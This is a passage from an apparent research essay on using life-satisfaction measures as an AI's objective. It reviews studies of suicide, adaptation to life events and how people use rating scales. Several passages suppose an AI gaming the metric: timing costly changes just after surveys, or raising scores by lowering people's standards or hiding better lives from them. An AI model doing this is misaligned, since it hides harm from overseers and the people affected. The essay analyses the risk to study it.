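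Daly and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that unhappy people feel worse when those around them are happy. If they are right, an AI that made most people more satisfied would raise the average while increasing the danger to those it failed to help. If the 9.8 society included a small, miserable minority, their situation would be especially painful because almost everyone around them would be highly satisfied.

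Later researchers looked at smaller places, where people are more likely to know how their neighbours are doing. Park and Peterson (2014), in *Suicide in Happy Places Revisited*, studied 44 of the largest American cities and found fewer suicides in the happier ones. However, the suicide data are from 2004 and the happiness survey is from 2010, after a severe recession, which weakens the comparison.

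Pendergast, Wadsworth and Kubrin (2019), in *Suicide in Happy Places*, used the same health survey as Daly and colleagues but compared 1,563 counties. They found no significant relationship between satisfaction and suicide, whether or not they adjusted for population, region, health and access to guns. They also tested whether suicide was more common in counties where satisfaction was more unequal, as the theory about unhappy neighbours predicts. They found this only among people aged 45 to 54, and warn that one positive result among six age groups could be chance. Their measure of inequality was also poor, because it added up each respondent's squared distance from the county average and so grows with the number of people surveyed.

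Case and Deaton (2017), in *Suicide, Age, and Well-Being*, provide the clearest evidence that the correlation between life satisfaction and suicide depends on the type of area compared. They found a small positive correlation between scores on Gallup's ladder question and white non-Hispanic suicide rates across US states, but a small negative one across counties using the same measures. Across countries, Rajkumar (2023), in *The association between nation-level social and economic indices and suicide rates*, found practically no relationship between suicide rates and World Happiness Report scores.

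| Study | Places compared | Correlation between satisfaction and suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Daly and colleagues | 21 Western countries | 0.36 |
| Rajkumar | About 150 countries | −0.09 |
| Daly and colleagues | 50 US states and the District of Columbia | 0.25 |
| Case and Deaton | 50 US states | 0.16 |
| Pendergast and colleagues | 1,563 US counties | −0.04 |
| Case and Deaton | 2,102 US counties | −0.12 |
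| Park and Peterson | 44 US cities | −0.37 |

### Why the size of the area matters

If unhappy people suffer by comparing themselves with others, they probably compare themselves with people they meet. In CU Boulder's *The paradox of 'suicide in happy places' seems not to exist*, Tim Wadsworth, who co-wrote the county study, accepts that other people in Boulder influence him. He finds it much less plausible that Californians compare themselves with people in distant parts of California. Even a real correlation across states is therefore poor evidence for this theory.

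States also mix rural and urban areas. Rural Americans report more satisfaction than city dwellers and have higher suicide rates. A state with many rural residents will therefore tend to score high on both, even if satisfaction and suicide are unrelated within rural areas and within cities. Pendergast and colleagues add that the health survey oversampled rural people, who made up 57% of the sample but 19% of the population. Oversampling can't fully explain the correlation, because Case and Deaton also found a positive correlation across states using a different survey.

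Region probably explains more of it. Several of the most satisfied states are in what Case and Deaton call the suicide belt, which runs through the mountain West. When they compared counties, adjusting for region, income, religion, pain and several other factors, a one-point higher average ladder score was associated with 1.3 to 3.6 fewer suicides per 100,000 people.

The same problem appears in Europe. Within both western and eastern Europe, the more satisfied countries have more suicides. But eastern Europe has lower satisfaction and more suicides than western Europe, so the correlation across all the countries is negative. Each correlation is correct for the countries it covers, so someone who wanted to show that satisfaction prevents suicide, or causes it, could pick whichever one suited them.

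Case and Deaton avoided some of these difficulties by comparing old and young people within each country. In countries where older people rate their lives lower than younger people do, older people are also relatively more likely to die by suicide. If people in one country use the answer scale more generously than people in another, this affects old and young alike and mostly cancels out. The result suggests that life evaluations do contain some information about despair, and that differences between countries often obscure it.

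### When the average and the suicide rate both rise

Satisfaction and suicide could rise together even if nobody envied their neighbours. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve, and the least satisfied 12.6 people in 100,000 die by suicide. If everyone's satisfaction rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, the suicide rate would fall to about 8.5. But if the spread of satisfaction also grew by 5%, the rate would rise to about 17, an increase of more than a third, even though average satisfaction had improved.

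Case and Deaton found essentially no correlation across American states between suicide and the share of people with very low life ratings, meaning 3 or below. Reports of physical pain were much more closely correlated with suicide, at 0.39 across states and 0.34 across counties. Life ratings also fail to explain the largest difference in the American data, which is between men and women. Men were almost four times as likely as women to die by suicide, yet they rated their lives only about 0.2 points lower.

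The most troubling comparison is over time. From 2010 to 2013, Americans' average rating of their lives rose for both men and women, and so did their suicide rates, even after Case and Deaton adjusted for age, education, race and marital status. They link the rise in middle-aged suicides to an epidemic of pain, drug use and alcohol poisoning. Someone who looked only at these ratings would have thought that things were getting better. Four years is a short period, but this is a pattern we would expect if an average were missing a serious harm.

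### Durkheim on sudden prosperity

To show that prosperity could increase suicide, Durkheim pointed to Italy, where suicides rose by 36% between 1871 and 1877, while trade and wages were booming in the newly unified country. If hardship caused suicide, the number should have fallen. He blamed anomie, arguing that any abrupt change upsets people's shared sense of what someone in their position can reasonably expect. He thought suicide was so rare in Ireland and Calabria because poverty protected people by keeping their hopes small.

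Modern evidence supports him on crashes. According to a 2016 systematic review, *Mental health outcomes in times of economic recession*, suicides rose with unemployment in a study of 30 countries, especially in parts of eastern and southern Europe with weak social protection. But in Hungary the link was strong only three to five years after the recession began, and studies of Greece have had conflicting results.

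Most of the evidence contradicts Durkheim's claim that suicide rises during economic booms. Rajkumar cites an analysis of 175 countries in which economic growth was associated with slightly fewer suicides. Durkheim's theory also led later sociologists to expect more suicide among people of high social status, because society restrains them less, but Klugman (2013), in *The Role of Medico-Legal Systems in Producing Geographic Variation in Suicide Rates*, cites several studies that found the opposite. The World Happiness Report (2025) found that combined deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs had declined in three quarters of 59 countries, though they were still high and rising in the United States and South Korea.

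These findings do not quite refute Durkheim, because he was writing about changes large enough to disrupt a whole social order, while an ordinary upturn creates jobs and leaves most people's expectations as they were. The best modern example of such a change is the end of the Soviet Union, when suicides rose, but that was a collapse rather than a boom. A more relevant case would be a society that suddenly became rich while most of its people lost their jobs. No country in these data has been through that, so nobody knows whether the suicide rate would change as it does in a boom or in a recession.

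### Meaning in rich and poor countries

Suicide is a crude sign that people lack something to live for. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used a more direct measure in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014). Gallup had asked people in 132 countries whether they felt that their lives had an important purpose or meaning, and about nine in ten said yes. Average life satisfaction was higher in rich countries, as usual, but a sense of meaning was more common in poor ones. Countries where fewer people reported meaning also tended to have more suicides, while average satisfaction did not predict suicide.

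People in poorer countries were more religious, and Oishi and Diener found that this partly explained their greater sense of meaning, even after adjusting for education, birth rates and individualism. Religion may give people a purpose, or people in a religious society may find it harder to tell an interviewer that they have none. Answers to a yes-or-no question don't show which explanation is right or how strong a person's sense of purpose is.

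Participants in the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories, rate six areas of their lives from 0 to 10, including meaning and purpose, relationships, health and financial security. In the first results, which VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest overall score and Japan the lowest. Richer countries tended to do better on life evaluation and financial security, and worse on meaning and relationships. People who regularly attended religious services had higher scores in most countries. The pattern Oishi and Diener found therefore doesn't seem to come only from their yes-or-no question.

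If these results are right, average life satisfaction leaves out something that differs between rich and poor countries, and an AI that raised satisfaction by making every country more like the rich ones might leave people with less of it. But comparing countries at one point in time can't establish that growth reduces meaning. The Easterlin paradox is a reason for caution, since income and satisfaction are correlated across countries but may be only weakly correlated over time. Religion's role may also be changing. Dmitriev (2024) compared possible causes of suicide in 172 countries over 20 years and found that religious affiliation had become less important in recent years and unemployment more important.

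### From countries to people

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them. For example, in a hypothetical rich country 80% of people are satisfied, and in a poor one 40% are. In the rich country, 90% of satisfied people and 70% of dissatisfied people find their lives meaningful. In the poor country, the figures are 98% and 92%.

| | Satisfied | Find life meaningful |
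|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 80% | 86% |
| Poor country | 40% | 94% |

In this example, people in the more satisfied country are less likely to find their lives meaningful, yet within each country satisfied people are more likely to do so. The difference between the countries can arise without satisfaction reducing anyone's sense of purpose, although the national figures alone might suggest that it does.

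The fallacy doesn't arise when a question is only about averages. A government that relies on average satisfaction needs to know whether it can rise while suicides increase, and American figures show that this happened from 2010 to 2013. The figures don't show whether the people who became more satisfied lost anything, or whether their satisfaction had any effect on those who died.

For suicide, data on individuals show the opposite pattern to the comparison of states. Case and Deaton describe a study that followed 29,173 Finnish adults from 1976 to 1995 and found that the more satisfied were less likely to die by suicide. The study measured satisfaction with questions about interest in life, happiness, ease of living and loneliness, which come close to a test for depression. Daly and colleagues accept that a person's own happiness protects against suicide and claim only that other people's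 happiness raises the risk. Testing that claim would require data on how satisfied people were before they died and how satisfied their neighbours were. Pendergast and colleagues knew of no data set with both.

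## Studies of adaptation that follow the same people for years

National averages can't show whether a particular person who lost something got used to the loss. The most famous study of that question is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). The psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 recent winners of large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness 4.00 on average, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96.

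As Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, this study does not show that lottery winners are no happier than anyone else or that paralysed people are just as happy, though people often cite it as proof of both. The accident victims were less happy than the comparison group, and the difference was statistically significant. The winners scored slightly higher than the comparison group, which could have been chance. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of one point, a gap between two groups of 22 would have had to reach about 0.6 points to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from winning.

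Another problem is that nobody had interviewed the victims before their accidents. They rated their past happiness 4.41, while the comparison group rated theirs 3.32. The victims may have remembered their old lives too fondly, or they may really have been happier, in which case comparing them with other people understates what they lost. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) think the second explanation is possible, because outgoing people may be more likely to do the things that cause spinal injuries.

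### Comparing people with themselves

In a panel study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly, usually once a year, so they can compare each person's ratings before and after an event. This matters because events don't happen to people at random. Unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, and happy people are more likely to marry.

Clark and colleagues used 20 years of the German Socio-Economic Panel, from 1984 to 2003, with more than 130,000 yearly interviews. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. In simplified form, the model for unemployment is

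satisfaction = *α* + *θ*₀*U*₀ + *θ*₁*U*₁ + … + *θ*₅*U*₅ + other circumstances

Here *α* is a separate constant for each person, which absorbs any lasting tendency to be cheerful or gloomy. *U*₀ is 1 if the person has been unemployed for less than a year and 0 otherwise, *U*₁ is 1 after one to two years, and so on up to *U*₅ for five years or more. The *θ* values will all be about the same if people don't adapt, and the later ones will be close to zero if they adapt fully.

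| Points on a 0–10 scale | First year | Second year | Third year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, men | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.39 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Widowhood, men | −1.02 | −0.21 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Widowhood, women | −1.02 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| Continuing unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Continuing unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.15 |

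The gain from marrying was gone by the third year. Losing a spouse caused the largest drop of any event in the study, but people regained most of it within two years. The widowhood figures seem to compare widows with single people, who scored about 0.2 points lower than married people, so widows probably took closer to five years to return to their married level. People also recovered from divorce, and the lift from having a child was over within two years.

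Unemployment was the exception. The model compares unemployed people with people outside the labour force, such as students and homemakers, and employed men scored 0.23 points higher than that reference group. A man who went from a job to unemployment therefore lost about one point in the first year and was still 0.75 points down after five years. The model holds income and health constant, so this loss comes on top of any effect of having less money. The long-run figures rest on only 70 interviews with men and 33 with women who had been out of work for five years or more, so the apparent recovery among women could be chance.

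Full adaptation on average also doesn't mean that everyone adapts. If 70% of widows ended up 0.3 points more satisfied than before and 30% ended up 0.7 points less satisfied, the average change would be zero. Some people may feel relief after years of caring for a dying spouse, while others never recover. Clark and colleagues suggest that later research look for such groups.

### Losing a job and staying without one

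Newer work with much more data supports the same pattern for marriage and widowhood but seems to contradict it for unemployment. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) combined seven panels from Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, with 196,256 people. It also compared people with themselves over time. It reported changes in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is about 1.8 points in the German data that Clark and colleagues used.

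Haehner and colleagues found that marriage raised life satisfaction by 0.22 standard deviations after one year, 0.19 after two and only 0.02 in later years. Widowhood lowered it by 0.47 after one year and 0.26 after two, and unemployment lowered it by 0.15 after one year and 0.08 after two. They found no significant effect of either in later years.

The two studies tracked different groups. Haehner and colleagues followed everyone who became unemployed, including people who soon found another job. Clark and colleagues followed people only while they were out of work, because the rise in satisfaction from finding a job would otherwise look like adaptation. Their results for layoffs do include people who found new work, and there the drop in satisfaction also fades within about two years. So most people recover from losing a job, apparently because they find another one, and those who don't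 find one stay dissatisfied. In an economy where the jobs never came back, people would be more like those who don't find one.

Unemployment may have a lasting effect even on people who return to work. In *Unemployment Alters the Set-Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues reported that Germans who had been unemployed did not, on average, fully regain their earlier satisfaction after finding a new job. The larger data set suggests that any such effect is small for most people.

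Life events also come in clusters, which makes their effects hard to separate. Someone who separates from a partner may move house, change jobs and meet someone new within a year or two. Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, in *Life events and life satisfaction*, analysed 41,402 events in the lives of 40,121 Germans and tried several ways of isolating the effect of each kind of event. Unemployment and the death of a partner or child lowered satisfaction whichever method they used. The estimates for romantic relationships and childbearing varied a little more between methods.

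Effects also begin before the event. Women's satisfaction was already down by 0.53 points in the year before they lost their husbands, presumably because many of the husbands were ill. If researchers had used that year as the baseline, the second year of widowhood would have looked like an improvement of 0.2 points. Men's satisfaction was lower up to four years before they became unemployed. Measuring the effect of a change therefore requires ratings from well before it.

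Panel studies are much worse at measuring the effects of changes that happen gradually or to everyone at once. Unlike widowhood, the decline of a skill or of citizens' political influence usually has no specific date, so researchers have no clear before and after to compare. Clark and colleagues also include a separate term for each calendar year, which absorbs anything that affects all Germans equally in that year. This is sensible for isolating the effect of losing a job, but it would also hide the effect of a loss shared by the whole country.

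### Disability

Oswald and Powdthavee studied people in the British Household Panel Survey who became too disabled to work. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. For the 61 people with at least five consecutive years of ratings, the average was about 4.8 in the two years before disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later. By then, they had regained a little over a third of the loss.

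Oswald and Powdthavee estimated how much a current disability lowers satisfaction, depending on how many of the previous three years the person had also been disabled. They classed a disability as severe if it kept the person from doing one or more everyday activities, such as climbing stairs or getting dressed. A moderate disability lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points at first and 0.2 points after three years, which is adaptation of about 50%. A severe disability lowered it by 0.6 points at first and 0.4 points after three years, which is adaptation of a little over 30%.

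These percentages depend heavily on the sample and the statistical method. Among people who stayed in the panel throughout, adaptation to severe disability was over 60%, and adaptation to moderate disability may have been complete. Lucas (2007) used the same British and German surveys and found essentially no adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee think the statistical methods explain the difference. Their preferred method uses only changes within each person's life, whereas they describe his as closer to one that also uses differences between people. When they used that kind of method, they no longer found adaptation.

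Their choice seems better suited to the question, since people who have been disabled for years may have been less satisfied to begin with. But the disagreement shows how much the answer depends on the model. Part of the recovery could also be rescaling, as Prati and Senik suggest. Neither analysis supports the popular idea that people routinely get over a severe disability completely.

### Lottery winners who stayed satisfied

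The best evidence that a gain in well-being can last comes from a study of Swedish lottery players. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed players 5 to 22 years after a large draw and compared those who had won big prizes with similar players who hadn't. Because chance decides who wins, the researchers could attribute the difference in well-being to the money without having ratings from before the draw.

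The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and the effect showed no sign of fading. This is hard to reconcile with the "hedonic treadmill", the theory that people always drift back to a fixed level of well-being. In the German data, the effect of marriage disappeared in about two years. The difference may be that people can keep using money to solve new problems.

The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, an account from SOFI, a social research institute at Stockholm University, lists what the players were asked. They rated their happiness on a scale from "extremely unhappy" to "extremely happy". The mental health questions covered anxiety, poor sleep, difficulty concentrating and whether they felt able to solve everyday problems. An AI that maximized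 life satisfaction would therefore have more reason to hand out money than one that maximized happiness.

A similar difference appears across many kinds of events. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined results from 188 publications covering 65,911 people, and found that events generally had stronger and more consistent effects on how people judge their lives than on how they feel. When a study reports that people have adapted, it helps to know which of these it measured.

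The Swedish result is consistent with the Easterlin paradox, because lottery winners get richer while their neighbours don't. If part of the winners' satisfaction comes from comparing themselves with others, giving everyone the same prize would raise satisfaction less.

### A loss that fades before the survey

Suppose an AI makes a change that costs a man one point of life satisfaction at first, and the cost halves every year as he gets used to it. After *t* years, he is 2^(−*t*) points less satisfied than he would have been. His total loss up to year *T* is the area under that curve:

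total loss = (1 − 2^(−*T*)) / ln 2

The unit is point-years, so being one point less satisfied for a year is a loss of one point-year.

| Years since the change | Loss at that moment, in points | Total loss so far, in point-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.40 |

A survey after five years would find his satisfaction 0.03 points lower. A national survey could miss a loss this small even if the change had affected everyone. By then, he would have suffered 97% of the dissatisfaction the change would ever cause him.

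Suppose the change also raises his satisfaction permanently by 0.05 points. If the AI's objective is his rating after five years, the change improves it by about 0.02 points, and the AI should make the change. If the objective is his satisfaction summed over the five years, the change brings a gain of 0.25 point-years and a loss of 1.40, and the AI should not make it. The permanent gain would take about 29 years to make up for the loss. Over a long enough period both objectives favour the change, but only the summed one counts the bad years.

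The problem gets worse if the AI makes a change like this every five years, just after each survey. Every survey would show a loss of about 0.03 points, while people's satisfaction would be 0.29 points lower on average for as long as this went on. This could happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. If it tried many schedules and kept the ones with the best survey results, it would end up with those that gave people time to recover before the next survey.

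Summing the German figures over several years also changes which event looks worse for men. In the first year, widowhood is worse than unemployment. Over five years, a man loses about 3.6 point-years to continuing unemployment and about 1.5 to widowhood, although the widowhood figure is based on only 123 men. For women, the totals are about 2.0 and 1.1. A government that set priorities by these totals, without counting the life of the person who died, would spend more on preventing five years of unemployment than on preventing the death of a spouse.

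That ranking should make us suspicious of the metric. A widower who has got used to living without his wife may eventually rate his life as highly as ever and still consider her death the worst thing that ever happened to him. Summing his satisfaction over time measures his grief more accurately than a single late survey does, but it still omits any harm beyond that grief.

Asking people in advance how long a loss will hurt wouldn't help much. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared the satisfaction people predicted in their first interview after an event with how satisfied they were five years later. After widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, the predictions were systematically wrong, at least partly because people didn't expect to adapt. Measuring the total loss requires asking people repeatedly as they adapt.

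### Recovered feeling and recovered capacity

Suppose two women go blind, and each rates her life 8 before, 6 just afterwards and 8 again three years later. One has learned Braille and reads as much as she used to. The other no longer reads and has stopped missing books. Their satisfaction is identical at every point, so even a metric that sums it over time gives them the same score.

Oswald and Powdthavee raise the objection to their own study that a person who learns Braille may become more satisfied without having adapted in the usual sense. They reply that some disabilities also get worse over time, which would push satisfaction the other way. That may be a fair answer for estimating average adaptation, but it doesn't help determine which of the two women still can't read.

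The distinction matters in court. Oswald and Powdthavee describe a judge who wants to give a disabled person enough money to restore their original level of well-being. As the person adapts, the sum needed falls. By this rule, the woman who has stopped missing books is owed nothing more for her present condition once her rating is back at 8. Similarly, an AI that maximized her satisfaction could teach her Braille or help her stop caring about reading, and it would choose whichever took fewer resources.

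Whether she is still harmed depends on the theory of well-being, as it does for the woman with the AI assistant. For a hedonist, the harm ended when her days became as pleasant as before, though the unpleasant years still count. If being able to read is good in itself, the harm continues.

One possible check is to give people back what they lost and see whether their ratings rise. The German estimates imply that a man who found work after five years of unemployment would gain about 0.75 points, so he hadn't adapted to being unemployed. But the check can mislead when people are out of practice. If the woman who lets an AI assistant run her life had to make her own decisions again, she would probably be less satisfied at first because she would find deciding hard. Her lower rating wouldn't show that she was better off without the ability.

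Even a hedonist has a reason to care about capacity that people no longer miss. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that her assistant stops working, and that she would then spend a year three points less satisfied because she couldn't manage alone. Her expected loss is 0.06 points a year, twice what the five-year survey found in the earlier example, and her ratings would show none of it unless the assistant failed.

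## Studies of how people use satisfaction scales

People's ideas of the best and worst possible lives can change, so a step on a satisfaction scale has no fixed size. A person whose rating goes from 6 back to 8 may feel better, or may have lowered their standard for an 8. Panel researchers usually take the recovery as evidence that the person feels better.

Suppose two men lose their jobs when a factory closes. Each rates his life 8 before the closure, 6 just after it and 8 again three years later. The first man has adapted and is as satisfied as he was before. The second is still as dissatisfied as when he answered 6, but everyone he knows is out of work too, and he now thinks a life like his should be rated 8. The second man has rescaled his answers, which the well-being researcher Mark Fabian calls scale norming. A hedonist would say that the first man's harm is over, but even a hedonist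 should agree that the second man's harm continues and that his rating doesn't show it.

### A shift and a stretch

Prati and Senik describe rescaling with a simple formula:

reported score = (latent satisfaction − *k*) / *d*

They measure latent satisfaction in steps of the scale as people used it in a starting year. The number *k* is the latent satisfaction of the worst possible life, which was 0 in the starting year. The number *d* is the distance between the worst and best possible lives relative to that year, so it starts at 1. Changing *k* shifts the whole scale up or down, and changing *d* stretches or shrinks it.

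| What has changed | Latent satisfaction | *k* | *d* | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| The best possible life has improved by a tenth | 8 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Both ends of the scale have moved up two steps | 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| A loss, along with a more modest idea of the best life | 6.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 8 |
| The same change of scale in the near-optimal society | 7.84 | 0 | 0.8 | 9.8 |

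The second and third rows are Prati and Senik's own examples, in which people are as satisfied as ever but grade more strictly. In the fourth row, a person loses a fifth of their satisfaction, and their idea of the best possible life shrinks by the same proportion, so they still report an 8.

An AI that maximizes the reported score could therefore raise it by making people more satisfied or by changing *k* or *d*. It could shrink *d* by convincing people that nobody could live much better than they do, or by keeping them from finding out about better lives.

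### What people remember

A single rating can't show which of the three quantities has changed, so Prati and Senik also ask people how satisfied they were in the past. People who rate both their present life and their life five years ago presumably use today's scale for both. If their ratings of the past differ from the ratings people gave at the time, either the scale has changed or their memories are wrong.

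Ukrainians rated their lives 4.66 on average in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023. But those interviewed in 2023 rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56. Prati and Senik add 0.12 to this, because people tend to remember the past as slightly worse than they rated it at the time. A 4.66 in 2018 would then be 6.68 on the 2023 scale, so each step had shrunk to about 0.7 of an old one. Multiplying 4.67 by 0.7 gives about 3.3 on the 2018 scale, a fall of 1.4 points. This assumes that the scale shrank but did not shift. If it instead shifted without shrinking, the corrected figure is about 2.7.

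| | Reported average | Corrected, stretch only | Corrected, shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 to 7.11 | 6.59 to 17.21 | 6.59 to 12.68 |
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 to 7.69 | 7.30 to 6.71 | 7.30 to 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 to 6.72 | 6.72 to 6.61 | 6.72 to 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 to 4.67 | 4.66 to 3.26 | 4.66 to 2.66 |

The American figures can exceed 10 because they are measured in steps of the 1959 scale, much as economists state today's GDP in the prices of an earlier year. On this account, the Easterlin paradox largely disappears, because Americans became far more satisfied but also graded their lives more strictly. Prati and Senik don't believe that American satisfaction more than doubled. Their correction assumes that nobody adapts, while taking the reports at face value assumes that nobody rescales, and they expect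 the truth to lie in between.

The pandemic figures go the other way. Reported satisfaction rose slightly in Germany and France in 2020, when major anxiety and depressive disorders increased by about a quarter worldwide. In 2022, Germans rated 2020 about 0.6 points below 2019. The French evidence of a fall is much weaker. In 2020, French people rated 2020 and 2019 the same, at 6.72 on average, so the estimated fall comes entirely from the 0.12 points that Prati and Senik add to correct for memory. But in each of the three previous years, the French had rated the current year above the one before, so their comparison did change in 2020.

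### Why memory is the weak point

The 0.12 comes from a survey of 1,647 Americans, who rated their lives and two weeks later tried to recall the rating. Prati and Senik assume that the average error is the same after five years as after two weeks. To test this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income from one and two years earlier, and the average error was about the same for both. But people can work out an old salary from facts such as which job they had, and they may have no comparable way to check how satisfied they were.

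People may instead infer their past satisfaction from their circumstances rather than remember it, as Easterlin suggested. In 2022, a German who remembers the lockdowns might conclude that 2020 was a bad year, however it felt at the time. The American result is also sensitive to the size of the recall error, because the correction adds up over nine successive periods. If Americans underrated their lives of five years earlier by about 0.74 points instead of 0.12, the upward shift would disappear. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found an increase.

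Their earlier work suggests that the error isn't constant. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, Prati and Senik (2020) used surveys of more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France. Happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse. Among people in the British data who rated their lives 6 out of 7 two years running but said their satisfaction had changed, 91% said it had gone up. Prati and Senik interpreted such mismatches as memory errors in 2020, but in 2026 they interpreted most of the mismatch as rescaling. We can't tell from the data alone which interpretation is right.

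For Ukraine, the correction is probably too large, since an average below 5 implies many unhappy respondents. But for memory alone to explain the result, Ukrainians would have to remember 2018 as 1.9 points better than it was, a very large error in the opposite direction from the usual one. The war probably made Ukrainians less satisfied, and the standard question probably didn't detect the drop, though its size is uncertain. The two samples also contained different people, and millions had left the country between the surveys.

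In one of several checks on Prati and Senik's index, using a British panel, changes in the index had a correlation of up to 0.60 with people's answers about whether they were more satisfied than a year earlier, compared with 0.34 for changes in the reported score. In the version where the scale only shifts, however, the change in the index is just today's rating minus the remembered one. Respondents were therefore making almost the same comparison twice, which makes the higher correlation weaker evidence for the index.

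A more direct approach is to ask people whether their standards have changed. In an American survey of 1,627 people, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, and 20% said it was lower. Only 30% reported no change at either end of the scale. People may not be good judges of this, but their answers make it hard to believe that the scale stays fixed.

### Looking for rescaling without memory

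In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) looked for stretching of the satisfaction scale by checking whether major events move people's ratings as much as they used to. If losing a job hurts as much as ever but each step on the scale now represents a larger change in satisfaction, job loss will lower ratings by fewer steps. Harrison used about 650,000 observations of Germans from 1991 to 2022 to study unemployment, the death of a spouse, separation, new partnerships and moving in together. The average effect of these events on ratings shrank by about 35%. If the events matter as much as before, each step is now worth about one and a half old ones.

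One objection is that the events may matter less than they used to, for instance because separation carries less stigma. Harrison adjusted for people's ages and for how common each situation was in their region, which partly addresses this. The method also can't detect a shift of the whole scale, because moving both ends by the same amount leaves the differences between ratings unchanged.

Some evidence points against large rescaling. Harrison cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger, who found that people's circumstances had similar effects on their life satisfaction and on their feelings. Rescaling should mainly distort judgements of life as a whole, so they saw little sign of it.

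*What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* draws on interviews with 100 people in the United Kingdom about how they chose their ratings. Major shocks appeared to change what the points on the scale meant to them. Fabian also argues that people can rescale deliberately, for example by practising gratitude and comparing their life with that of someone who is ill. If an AI assistant reminded everyone each morning of people worse off than themselves, average satisfaction might well rise, but it would be hard to tell from the ratings whether people felt better or were only rating their lives more generously.

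### Two people, one number

People also differ in how they use a scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues measured this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023) with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They asked 3,358 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, things like how dark a grey circle was. Other questions described a situation, such as having a certain ability to remember things, and asked people to rate it as if it were their own.

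Someone who consistently gives higher numbers than another person for the same circles probably does so for life satisfaction as well. The data support this, though only weakly for the pictures. People's average ratings of the pictures had a correlation of 0.12 with their average ratings of their own well-being. For the described situations, the correlation was 0.39, but people may have filled in missing details from their own lives, which would inflate the figure.

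Benjamin and colleagues then estimated a shift and a stretch for each respondent, relative to the average one. As a check, they asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. Adjusting for scale use raised the standardized relationship between the two from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The adjustment barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and traits such as age and income, but it changed several of the links between anxiety and such traits. It also had a large effect on measured inequality in well-being, because more than half of the variance in ratings came from scale use and random errors in answering. The spread that the OECD asks statistics offices to publish therefore partly reflects how people use the scale.

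Following the same people over time removes only some of the differences in scale use. When respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, 55% of the variance in their shifts had persisted. In experiments, random assignment balances scale use between groups at the start, but as Benjamin and colleagues point out, the treatment itself may change how people use the scale.

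An AI's overseers could include the grey circles in every survey and watch for drift in how people rate them. This would catch a general tendency to give higher numbers. It would probably miss the rescaling that matters most in the 9.8 society, because someone whose idea of a good life has become more modest can still see how dark a circle is.

### Whether the steps are equal

Averaging ratings also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) object that the ratings establish only the order of satisfaction levels. Suppose everyone in a town answers 8, and after a new policy half answer 7 and half answer 10. The average rises from 8 to 8.5. But if the steps from 8 to 9 and from 9 to 10 are each only 0.4 times as large as the lower steps, a 10 is equal to 8.8, and the average has fallen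 to 7.9.

Bond and Lang argue that nearly any comparison of average happiness is open to this kind of reversal. They examined nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox and the effects of marriage and disability, and could establish none of them from the order of the answers alone. Whether the Easterlin paradox exists, for example, depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a log-normal curve, which has a long upper tail. They also object that people who give the same answer may not feel the same. In a Purdue University (2019) account of the work, Bond said that intensity could differ within a category in ways that no such study can measure.

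One reply is that most of the scales needed to reverse a finding are far-fetched. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how 1,268 people in Britain use the steps. They told half the participants to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with those of the other half. They also compared people's ratings of their height and weight with the real figures, and had people use sliders to show the spacing they had in mind.

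The unevenness score runs from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. The four methods gave scores between 0.105 and 0.151. On a 0–10 scale, a score of 0.15 means that step sizes have a standard deviation of 0.45 around an average of 1. The methods gave different results for which steps are larger, but none gave a score close to 1.

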